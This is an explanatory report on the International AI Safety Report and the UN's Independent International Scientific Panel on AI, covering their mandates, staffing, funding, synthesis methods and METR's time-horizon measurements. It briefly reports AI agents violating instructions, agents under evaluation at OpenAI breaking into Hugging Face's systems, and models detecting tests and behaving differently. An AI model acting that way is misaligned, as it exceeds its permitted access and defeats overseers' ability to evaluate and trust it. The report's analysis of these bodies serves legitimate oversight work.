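# Expert Bodies That Assess the Evidence on AI Without Power to Regulate

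## What are these expert bodies, and where did they come from?

Several groups of experts now collect the scientific research on artificial intelligence (AI), judge how strong it is and report to governments. None of them can make a rule, fine a company or stop a product. The two main efforts are the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report) and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel). Governments agreed to support the Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and the United Nations General Assembly created the UN Panel in August 2025.

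For example, the 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote in their first report, in July 2026, that there are "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and that evidence of agents already doing so was accumulating. (An AI agent is a system that can plan and act towards a goal by itself.) Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel, went further in its press release of 1 July 2026, saying that science currently cannot guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or because of malicious users.

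Five days later the Panel presented its findings in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. According to its *FAQ*, the Panel does not make or enforce rules or tell governments which policies to adopt. The Global Dialogue has no regulatory or enforcement powers either, so individual governments and the companies had to decide whether to act on the warning.

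### What counts as an evidence-synthesis body

An evidence-synthesis body is a group of experts that gathers, weighs and summarises existing research for decision-makers, and usually does no new experiments. Several other kinds of organisation work on AI risk, and news coverage often runs them together:

- A regulator is a public authority with legal power to set or enforce rules, for example by demanding documents, fining a company or restricting a product.
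- A testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests AI models itself but generally cannot compel access to them or block them.
- A standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, writes technical specifications, which companies can usually choose whether to follow unless a law or contract obliges them to.
- A campaign group wants a particular outcome and uses evidence to persuade others of it.

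The same people can work for more than one of these bodies. For instance, staff of the UK AI Security Institute serve in the Safety Report's secretariat, the team that organises the work and manages drafts.

These bodies mainly produce long public reports with short summaries for officials. The General Assembly asked the UN Panel for one such report a year. The Panel may also publish thematic briefs, short reports on a single subject, and update the Assembly on its work up to twice a year. The Panel's first report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety, and lists more than 380 references.

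A good part of these bodies' value comes from putting studies side by side. On jobs, for example, the UN Panel cites American research that found employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others. It also cites Danish research that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as a sign that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure is for young workers in exposed jobs, so the two studies may not be measuring the same thing. The Panel is more careful later in the report, where it lists labour-market effects among the subjects on which research does not yet allow a clear conclusion. A minister who had seen only one of the two studies would have had a much firmer view than the evidence supports.

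Governments want this kind of help because of what both groups call the evidence dilemma. The latest Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as improving quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. A government that acts early may lock in measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. A synthesis does not remove this dilemma, but it can show a government how much researchers know today, which is useful mainly to the many governments that cannot find out for themselves. According to the UN Panel, most governments, including those of many rich countries, lack the specialists to evaluate frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time).

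### What "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" means

The UN Panel describes its work as policy-relevant but non-prescriptive, meaning that it informs governments' choices without telling them what to choose.

Independent safety testing illustrates the difference between a finding and a recommendation. The UN Panel found that the companies under evaluation largely design the evaluation methods, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. It concluded that without rigorous third-party assessment of the kind that exists for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". These are findings, whereas a recommendation would be that governments should require every developer of a frontier model to pass an independent test before release. Someone could accept the findings and still reject the recommendation, perhaps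 because they think the test would cost too much, favour large companies, or be better left to insurers. Scientists can inform those judgements, but they cannot settle them just by knowing how AI works.

The Safety Report works under a similar restriction. Its interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), described technical methods for reducing risk that "developers can employ and regulators can require", and added that all of them have limitations. Officials have to decide whether to use the methods.

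In practice, these bodies find it hard to avoid recommending policy. The UN Panel wrote that AI agents are a step change that "demands action", and that legal incentives "are needed" for companies to build safer systems. It also argued against banning minors from all access to generative AI, because a ban would conflict with beneficial uses in education and healthcare and would not protect adults. These are effectively recommendations, although the calls for action do not specify a law, a deadline or a responsible authority. The Safety Report's own restriction has also loosened slightly. The 2023 plan ruled out all policy and regulatory recommendations, while the 2026 edition rules out only "specific" policy recommendations.

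A deeper objection is that a report can push policy in some direction without recommending anything. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argued that the Panel's apparent attempt at neutrality was itself political. Salvaggio mainly objects to the Panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", which doesn't mention the people who design and train them, and expects governments to carry that omission into their policies. The point about definitions seems right, since lawmakers do borrow them, but the criticism is too strong as a description of the whole report. The Panel also wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release, and Salvaggio quotes a passage in which it traces harm to design and deployment decisions.

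The restriction applies to the bodies, but their members can still speak for themselves. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September 2026, Bengio told the Council that it faced an unprecedented threat from uncontrolled AI and urged it to act. Listeners may not always notice whether he is speaking as a co-chair reporting findings or as a scientist with a view on what governments should do.

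### From Bletchley to the Safety Report

The Safety Report came first. On 1 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit, the governments present issued the Bletchley Declaration, which committed them to building a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. The next day, the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the countries represented would support an international report on the subject. Its list of these countries had 30 entries, including the United States, China and the European Union.

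The writers' job was limited to summarising the best existing research and identifying priorities for further research, and they would publish before the next summit. The UK supplied the secretariat and commissioned Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (the highest prize in computer science), to chair the work. An Expert Advisory Panel of government nominees would comment on drafts.

Bengio's team published the interim report in May 2024, about six months later. It had 75 contributors, including nominees of 30 countries, the EU and the UN, but the independent experts writing it had full discretion over the text. The report covered only general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task, such as the models behind chatbots. It also recorded the experts' disagreements. Some thought a slowdown in AI progress was by far the most likely outcome, while others thought extremely rapid progress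 was possible or even likely.

The first full edition, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in France. The number of experts rose to 100, with nominees from 33 countries and intergovernmental organisations.

By that autumn, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report to capture, as they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Research later cited by the UN Panel supports them. It found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months, which means the tasks become roughly three to eight times longer from one annual report to the next.

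In response, the team began publishing Key Updates, shorter reports between editions, and released two in 2025. *First key update* (2025), which the Australian government hosts, came out on 15 October and covered new capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) followed on 25 November and covered technical safeguards and risk management.

The second full edition appeared on 3 February 2026. It is narrower than the first and concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, partly so that their work would complement that of the new UN Panel. The United States is missing from the edition's list of countries and organisations with nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, although a US Department of Commerce official had served on the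 panel for the interim report.

### The UN's route to a panel of its own

The UN was working on a similar idea over the same period. In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI to advise on international cooperation. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), proposed a permanent scientific panel and a permanent global dialogue open to every country.

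Member states took up both proposals in September 2024 in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation adopted as part of the Pact for the Future. Paragraph 56 commits them to setting up a multidisciplinary panel with balanced geographic representation. The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, reprints the paragraph under *Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence for the benefit of humanity*.

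Negotiating the details took most of another year. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), by consensus. The resolution created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue and limited both to the non-military domain, so the UN Panel does not assess autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI.

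The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, as co-chairs. They released their report on 1 July, less than four months later, which helps to explain why they called it preliminary. The UN Panel has since published its first thematic brief, on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Panel announced the brief on 21 September 2026 under the heading *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. It plans its next annual report for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

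There are two of these bodies because they differ in scope and membership. The Safety Report covers emerging risks from general-purpose AI, whereas the UN Panel also has to assess opportunities and wider effects on society. The Safety Report grew out of a summit of about 30 participants, while the UN Panel reports to every member state. The Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, are not engaged in the major discussions on AI governance.

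The two reports are not fully independent, however, so a government should not treat their agreement as two separate teams reaching the same answer. Bengio leads the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. Two other Panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the 2026 Safety Report. The UN Panel also cites that edition for some of its central points, including the evidence dilemma and the finding about developer goodwill.

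### Other bodies that do similar work

Some older or more specialised groups do part of the same job. The UN Secretary-General has a separate Scientific Advisory Board, which advises senior UN officials on all scientific disciplines. Bengio was a member when the UK commissioned the first Safety Report. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, collects evidence on AI and adopts recommendations to governments. It supplied research for the scenarios of future AI progress in the 2026 Safety Report. Stanford University compiles data each year in the AI Index, which the UN Panel uses for several of its figures.

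| Body | Sponsor | Main output on AI | Does it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI (finished in 2024) | UN Secretary-General | *Governing AI for Humanity* | Yes; it proposed the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue |
| UN Scientific Advisory Board (active) | UN Secretary-General | Scientific advice within the UN, not limited to AI | It advises UN leaders rather than governments |
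| OECD (active) | Member governments | Studies, scenarios, an AI index and a database of AI incidents | Yes; its member governments adopted a Recommendation on AI in 2019 |
| AI Index (latest edition 2026) | Stanford University | Annual data report | No; it compiles data |

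## How are they set up, staffed and paid for?

The UK government commissions the Safety Report, while the UN's member states created the UN Panel by resolution. Many of their other differences follow from this. The UK can pay the Safety Report's writers and adjust the project from one edition to the next, but the project could end if the government changed its mind. The UN Panel has a firmer legal basis and members from every region, but its members are unpaid, and it relies on a small UN office and on donors.

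| | Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founding document | Agreement at Bletchley, November 2023; UK principles and procedures, February 2024 | General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Who appoints the experts | The Chair picks the writers; governments nominate the Expert Advisory Panel | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Size | 33 writers for the 2026 edition, plus advisers and reviewers | 40 members |
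| Term | One edition at a time | Three years, to February 2029 |
| Chair | Yoshua Bengio, by ministerial appointment | Two co-chairs, whom the members elect |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Quebec research institute | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with staff from other UN bodies |
| Money | UK government contracts | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |
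| Scope | General-purpose AI; only "emerging risks" since 2026 | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military uses |
| End date | No fixed date | No fixed date, but a possible review from September 2027 |

### The rules of the Safety Report

The Safety Report's rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of principles and procedures. It makes the Chair responsible for a report from beginning to end. The Chair takes advice but makes the final decisions on the report's scope, content and wording, and on who joins the writing group. Resolution 79/325 gives the UN Panel's co-chairs no such authority, so Bengio has much more formal control over the Safety Report than over the UN Panel's work.

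Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country that attended the Bletchley summit can nominate one person, and the UN, the EU and the OECD have nominees too. The panel should meet at least twice for each report and comment on drafts, but if its members cannot agree, the Chair decides. After publication, members should also promote the findings in their own countries.

The nominees include officials, academics and business people. According to the July 2025 membership list on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* pages, France nominated its national coordinator for AI, Canada its chief science adviser, and Japan the chief technology officer of Sony Group. Brazil and China nominated professors. The places for Australia and the Philippines were vacant. The United States still had a nominee then, so it seems to have left the panel in the seven months before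 the second edition came out.

It isn't clear which rules now apply. The 2024 procedures cover only the interim report and the first full edition, and they call for a review before any further reports. By October 2025, the update log on the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page recorded only one change to these documents, the new membership list. Unless the government issued a newer version after that, no published rules formally applied to the second edition.

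The team seems to have kept to the old rules anyway. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) say that the Chair still has ultimate responsibility and the writers have full discretion over the text. They also describe more layers of review than the 2024 document requires. Specialists outside the team check early drafts, and then a consolidated draft goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society groups.

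### Who writes the Safety Report and what it costs

The second edition had two lead writers, three chapter leads and 28 other writers, mostly from universities and research organisations. Another 24 researchers served as senior advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Of the secretariat's 14 people, nine worked at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila, which Bengio founded. Under the 2024 procedures, the secretariat handles recruiting writers, advises the Chair on whom to choose, convenes the Expert Advisory Panel and coordinates edits after the panel comments. It also advises the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. That gives government staff some influence over how the report presents its findings, although the Chair can overrule them.

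The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has published three contracts for the work:

- DSIT's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) records £200,000 for Mila to deliver the first full edition and the interim report. The department concluded the contract in August 2024, three months after the interim report came out.
- DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) sets out a £720,000 contract with Mila for the second edition. The award notice gives its estimated dates as June 2025 to March 2026.
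- DSIT (2025) also paid a translation company £62,820 to translate the second edition.

Together these contracts come to just under £983,000 for two full editions and an interim report. The total cost is higher, because the contracts do not cover the salaries of the civil servants in the secretariat or the time of the reviewers and the Expert Advisory Panel.

The Safety Report pays for writing, which is unusual for an international scientific assessment. Under the £720,000 contract, Mila had to recruit and pay the technical specialists who write the content, along with designers, proofreaders and copyeditors. It's not clear from the notice how many of the 33 writers were paid, or how much.

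DSIT awarded both Mila contracts without a competition. For the second, it argued that the writers must be accountable to Bengio as Chair, and that hiring them through his institute creates a direct link. This is a reasonable way to keep civil servants from directing the writers. It also makes the project depend heavily on one person, since a new Chair from another institution would presumably need a new contractor.

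The project also depends on one government. The UK's Secretary of State extended Bengio's appointment by 12 months for the second edition. In a 2026 answer that appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government still described the UK as the report's secretariat. But no treaty or resolution obliges the UK to continue.

### How the UN chose its 40 experts

The UN used a much more formal process to select its Panel's members. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly told the Secretary-General to publish an open call with criteria and to recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. The criteria were outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. Governments could nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General had to give these nominations "due consideration", but no government had a right to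 a seat. UN employees were not eligible.

The call for candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates had to submit a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English. According to the panel's FAQ, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each place. The UN General Assembly appointed the Secretary-General's 40 candidates, 19 women and 21 men, in February 2026, with the United States voting against.

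The resolution allows at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. The UN Panel's 40 members have 37 nationalities, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members. This makes the panel far more diverse than most groups of AI experts.

However, the rule is based on members' nationality rather than where they work. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page shows that the members from Senegal and Latvia both teach at Princeton University, the member from Iran at Carnegie Mellon University, and the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis at Washington University in St. Louis. Counting the two Americans and an Italian who works for Salesforce and Stanford University, at least seven of the 40 members have their main post at an American institution. The Nigerian member works in Canada and the Egyptian member in Switzerland.

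The geographic balance still means something, because researchers who work abroad often keep close ties with their home countries. The member from Burkina Faso, for example, is a professor in Luxembourg who also co-founded an AI centre at a university in Ouagadougou. Other members work in Uganda, South Africa, Chile and Brazil. But a government that wants to know how AI works out in places with few computers and little data should look at where members do their research as well as at their nationalities.

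Members serve in a personal capacity. Applicants had to disclose all conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so while they serve. Members have the legal status of UN "experts on mission", which required each of them to promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Several work for AI companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as the resolution allows.

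The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and can add up to three vice-chairs. The co-chairs are Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, from the Philippines. The rule does not require either co-chair to have a technical background.

The Safety Report's Chair can look for a specialist on each topic and change the team for every edition, which suits a field where the important topics change quickly. The UN Panel, by contrast, has the same 40 people for three years, and the Assembly chose them partly for balance. They include a physicist who measures space radiation, a philosopher and an expert on children's rights. That range suits the Panel's wide mandate, but dividing 40 people among the seven areas in the first report leaves only about six for each. The Panel can partly make up for this by consulting outside experts, though the resolution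 allows this only "informally".

### What the UN Panel's staff can manage

Members of the UN Panel do this work on top of their regular jobs. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* described the position as "non-remunerated", meaning members receive no salary or fee.

The staff come mainly from the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, whose head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists 21 people:

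- Nine are from Gill's office, including Gill. They handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications.
- Three are from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching arm. They help with editing and drafting.
- Nine are rapporteurs on the staff of other parts of the UN, such as UNESCO, the ITU and the human rights office.

Three people help with drafting. They answer to the UN Panel on content and to their university on administrative matters. This arrangement is meant to stop UN officials from steering the science. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

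The two bodies share some people besides those who have written for both. In July 2025, Gill held the UN's seat on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel. India's nominee to that panel, Balaraman Ravindran, is now a member of the UN Panel.

The UN Panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online in about three months to produce its first report. That is close to one online meeting every working day, for people with full-time jobs in time zones from California to Australia. Not every member would have needed to attend every meeting, but this is a heavy load for volunteers.

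On this schedule, the UN Panel's forty volunteers, with three drafting assistants, could pool what they already knew, discuss the contested points and write a summary. They would probably have struggled to search the whole literature systematically or put a draft through several rounds of outside review. The Panel presents the report as a baseline for wider consultation with external experts, which implies that most of the consultation is still to come.

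The next report is due about ten months after the first, which should help. But the UN Panel has also promised thematic briefs on urgent subjects, and each one will take time from the same people who work on the annual report. The second Safety Report, by comparison, had a similar number of writers for a narrower subject, and a contract of about ten months paid for their work.

### The UN Panel's money

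The resolution gives the UN Panel no budget of its own. It asks the Secretary-General to provide staff support "within existing resources and mandates", which means without extra money from the UN's regular budget. It also encourages governments, companies, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily. A June 2025 draft (United Nations, 2025) already contained both provisions, so they were not a last-minute compromise.

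The UN does not always set up scientific panels this way. A few months earlier, member states had considered a 21-member panel on the effects of nuclear war. In the United Nations' *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024), the Secretary-General estimated the panel's cost and requested $61,400 for 2025, $109,800 for 2026 and $128,900 for 2027, mostly for documents, webcasts and video meetings. The Secretary-General also warned that the UN could not cover the first year's cost by cutting other activities. These sums are small, but with a request like this, member states at least know what they are agreeing to.

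For the UN Panel, "existing resources" mostly meant those of Gill's office, which had few to spare. The United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024) shows that the office's predecessor had 11 positions in November 2024, two of them vacant. The predecessor had received about $5.3 million in voluntary contributions since the start of 2021, mainly from the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a charity that funds work on AI.

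The Secretary-General asked for about $2.7 million for the new office in 2025, to create ten posts and move six existing ones from voluntary funding to the regular budget. The General Assembly's budget advisers supported the six existing posts but recommended against all ten new ones "at this stage". The advisers had no vote, but their advice shows there was little support for expanding the office. They gave it before the Assembly assigned the office a scientific panel to run.

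The UN Panel therefore depends on donors. The first report thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, for "financial and in-kind contributions". It adds that without these contributions the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". In-kind contributions are goods or services instead of cash, such as a meeting venue or a loaned member of staff.

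The report does not say how much each donor gave or how the money was spent. The resolution names one use, travel support for participants from developing countries. Since the members are unpaid, the rest probably goes towards meetings, staff and publication. The resolution also requires voluntary contributions to be public "in the interest of full transparency". Naming the donors partly achieves this, but readers would need the amounts to judge how much the UN Panel depends on any one of them.

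This is an uncertain way to fund a body that has to publish every year. Tech Policy Press' *UN reaches consensus on AI now comes the hard part* argued that the UN Panel needs predictable resources to be trusted, and noted that the UN's regular budget was already under strain.

### A comparison with the climate panel

The best-known model for these bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. Its annual operating budget is about $9 million, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. The two published contracts for the second Safety Report total roughly $1 million, about a ninth of that.

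The comparison is rough because the money buys different things. Researchers volunteer hundreds of hours to write the IPCC's reports. Most of the IPCC's funding helps representatives of developing countries and economies in transition attend its meetings (IPCC, 2026). The Safety Report's money goes to writers and production, and its contracts don't cover the civil servants who run it. The difference in budgets is therefore weak evidence of which body puts more scientific work into a report, but it suggests what the UN Panel would have to pay for governments from around the world to meet regularly in person.

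The IPCC also shows that voluntary funding can be fragile, even for a famous and long-established body. In 2025 it spent 6.9 million Swiss francs from its trust fund and received only 3.8 million, so the balance fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. The fund has shrunk by roughly 30% in recent years, which Inside Climate News links to the loss of American money. By the middle of 2026 the IPCC had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year, an IPCC representative told climate negotiators, according to the Pacific news agency PINA.

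The IPCC can draw on savings while it looks for new donors. Its chair, Jim Skea, expects the money to last for the reports planned up to 2029, except in some of the worst cases. The UN Panel began with four donors, three governments and one foundation, so losing one could matter quite soon.

### Why the UN Panel leaves out military AI

The limit on military subjects appears in the resolution's preamble rather than in its numbered instructions. The UN Panel still treats it as binding, and in its first report applies it even to the military aspects of the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies.

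The Assembly did not give a reason for the exclusion in the resolution. A likely reason is that it made agreement easier, since countries with advanced armed forces rarely want outside experts to assess their weapons programmes.

Whether a question falls within the UN Panel's mandate depends more on who is using an AI system than on what the system can do. The Panel can ask whether AI would help a terrorist group develop a dangerous pathogen, and it lists this among the questions on which the evidence is still poor. The same question about an army would fall outside its mandate. Cyberattacks are harder to classify, because it's often unclear at first whether the attacker is a criminal gang or a military unit. Governments should therefore not treat the Panel's reports as a full account of the dangers of AI.

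The Safety Report's 2024 procedures contain no such exclusion. They let the Chair decide the scope, so Bengio could narrow the second edition after consultations, without a vote by any government. The UN Panel can choose which subjects to emphasise, but only the Assembly can change its mandate.

### When the UN Panel's mandate comes up for review

The UN Panel has no expiry date. Under the resolution's final paragraph, the General Assembly "may" consider and decide whether the Panel's terms of reference should continue. It would do this at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027, as part of a wider review of the Global Digital Compact. Because the wording is "may", the Assembly could renew, change or end the mandate, or take no decision.

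By then, the UN Panel should have published two annual reports, which is not much to judge it by. Having to show results by 2027 also gives the Panel a reason to choose subjects it can report on quickly, even if others matter more in the long run.

The co-chairs of the Global Dialogue's second meeting are also to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance and pass the results to the Assembly's review. Earlier drafts of the resolution went further, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. One provided for negotiations on a declaration, and a still earlier one mentioned a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious.

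The members' terms run until February 2029, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, so a decision in 2027 to continue the Panel would not by itself decide who serves after that. The resolution has no rule on second terms or on replacing members who leave early. If the Assembly replaced all 40 members at once, the UN Panel would lose its experienced members just before it had to write another annual report.

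## How do they turn scattered research into findings?

Experts in any field follow roughly the same steps to synthesize research. They decide what to cover, look for studies, judge their quality, write a draft, send it to outsiders, revise it, and condense the result into a few pages for officials. In medicine, systematic reviewers usually publish their search terms and their rules for excluding studies so that another team could repeat the work. Neither AI body discloses that much. The Safety Report's team has disclosed a good deal about who checked its text, while the UN Panel has disclosed little about any of the steps.

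### What the two bodies disclose at each step

Bengio and colleagues explain that the Safety Report concentrates on emerging risks because scientific understanding is thinnest there. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote only that it focused on "some of the most pressing ones", without explaining how members picked them. Researchers at Umeå University in Sweden objected a week after the Panel's report came out. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that readers cannot tell whether catastrophic risk gets so much space because of a considered judgement or just because of the research interests of the Panel's best-known members.

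Neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel describes how it searched for studies. The Safety Report covers evidence published before December 2025, about two months before its release. The UN Panel gives no cut-off date, but it cites a news story from 1 June 2026, so members were still adding material a month before publication. Presumably both groups relied mainly on what their experts already knew. This is quick and works well for famous studies, but it can miss work from less connected places. The UN Panel warns that research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings, and an informal search could make this bias worse.

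Bengio and colleagues separate risks with solid data behind them, such as harms from AI-generated media, from risks that researchers know mainly through modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The UN Panel comments on the quality of evidence case by case. For example, it advises caution about companies' claims that AI caused layoffs, because some are exaggerated. It has not published general criteria for accepting or discounting a study.

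Neither list of contributors shows who drafted which chapter. The bodies differ much more on outside review. The Safety Report names about 30 civil society organisations and 18 companies as reviewers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The report doesn't reproduce the reviewers' comments or the writers' replies, which the IPCC publishes for its assessments, so outsiders can't see whether a company asked for a change and got it. The UN Panel describes no outside review of its first report, which it seems to have revised in its own meetings.

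The summary for policymakers is where meaning drifts most easily, and many officials will read nothing else. Two sentences in the UN Panel's executive summary differ from the text they condense:

- The summary credits automated chemistry laboratories with a more than tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. In the body of the report, the tenfold increase is in "data throughput", meaning how much data the laboratories produce. More data may lead to faster discoveries, but it isn't the same thing.
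- According to the summary, "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". In the body, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the finding applies only to the United States.

These are small slips, and neither changes the report's main conclusions. But someone comparing the summary with the chapters would have caught both.

### Why research on AI is hard to assess

Much of the research has not gone through peer review. Of the first 40 references in the UN Panel's report, 11 are preprints, which are papers that researchers post online before peer review. Another six are documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These early references mostly concern what AI can do, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the report. A panel in a slower field could wait for peer review, but by the time an AI paper has passed it, the paper's subject may be a model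 that few people still use.

Companies also control much of what outsiders can learn. They know how they trained a model and what their own safety tests found. When they withdraw a model from use, earlier experiments on it become hard to repeat. In January 2026 METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, re-estimated its results with a larger set of tasks, but it could do so for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer publicly available.

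Test results also age quickly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the top score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A minister would therefore learn little about the models of mid-2026 from a careful study of the best model from early 2025. High scores can mislead because a model may have memorised published answers during training, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

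This produces the evidence dilemma, which the two bodies describe slightly differently. In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues warn against acting too early as well as too late. The UN Panel puts more weight on the danger of waiting, because by the time good evidence exists, it might be too late to use it. Someone who read only the UN version could conclude that acting early has no downside, which is not what Bengio and colleagues believe.

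In 2025, several AI companies faced a version of this dilemma when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards rather than wait for proof of the danger. The UN Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" and proposes harder tests, better methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release. These would produce evidence sooner, but someone would still have to decide what to do in the meantime.

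### One finding from source to summary

The UN Panel's executive summary attributes its figure for software tasks, a doubling in length every four to seven months, to "one study". It doesn't name the study, but the body of the report includes a chart of METR's measurements and cites its paper, so METR is almost certainly the source.

For the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, took people a few seconds. One of the longer ones, making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster, took about eight hours. METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times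 for successful attempts, a type of average that limits the effect of very slow ones.

METR then had each AI system try each task about eight times, and fitted a curve for the system's probability of success, p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the number METR wants to estimate. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the task length at which the system should succeed half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon.

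The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR also calculated the horizon for 80% success, which was four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

The study has clear limits, most of which Kwa and colleagues point out. A computer can mark all of the tasks automatically, which is not true of most work. The systems did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those without clear feedback. The time a person needs for a task also depends heavily on who that person is. On a small set of problems in METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. A two-hour task is therefore one that takes a newcomer two hours, and a colleague who knows the project might finish it much sooner.

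"Half the time" can also mislead, because it is an average across tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of around that length, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By the time the UN Panel met, there were several doubling times to choose from. Some come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision with 228 tasks:

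| Source | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues | 2019 to early 2025 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| METR, with older estimates for early models | From 2019 | 196 days (6.4 months) |
| METR | From 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
| METR | From 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| Chart in the UN Panel's report | From October 2024 | 4.6 months |

The range "four to seven months" probably combines two rates, a faster one since 2023 and a slower one since 2019, rather than giving a margin of error around a single rate. If so, a reader of the summary would miss the acceleration. The rate since 2024 falls outside the range, although it covers a short period and few models.

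The measurements became less reliable as the models improved. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in the January revision had measured human times, and the rest had estimated ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that even the larger set of tasks was nearly "saturated", meaning that the best systems could do almost all of it. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the confidence interval for the horizon of one such system, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quoted a METR researcher who called the measurement "extremely noisy". In March, METR (2026) explained that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

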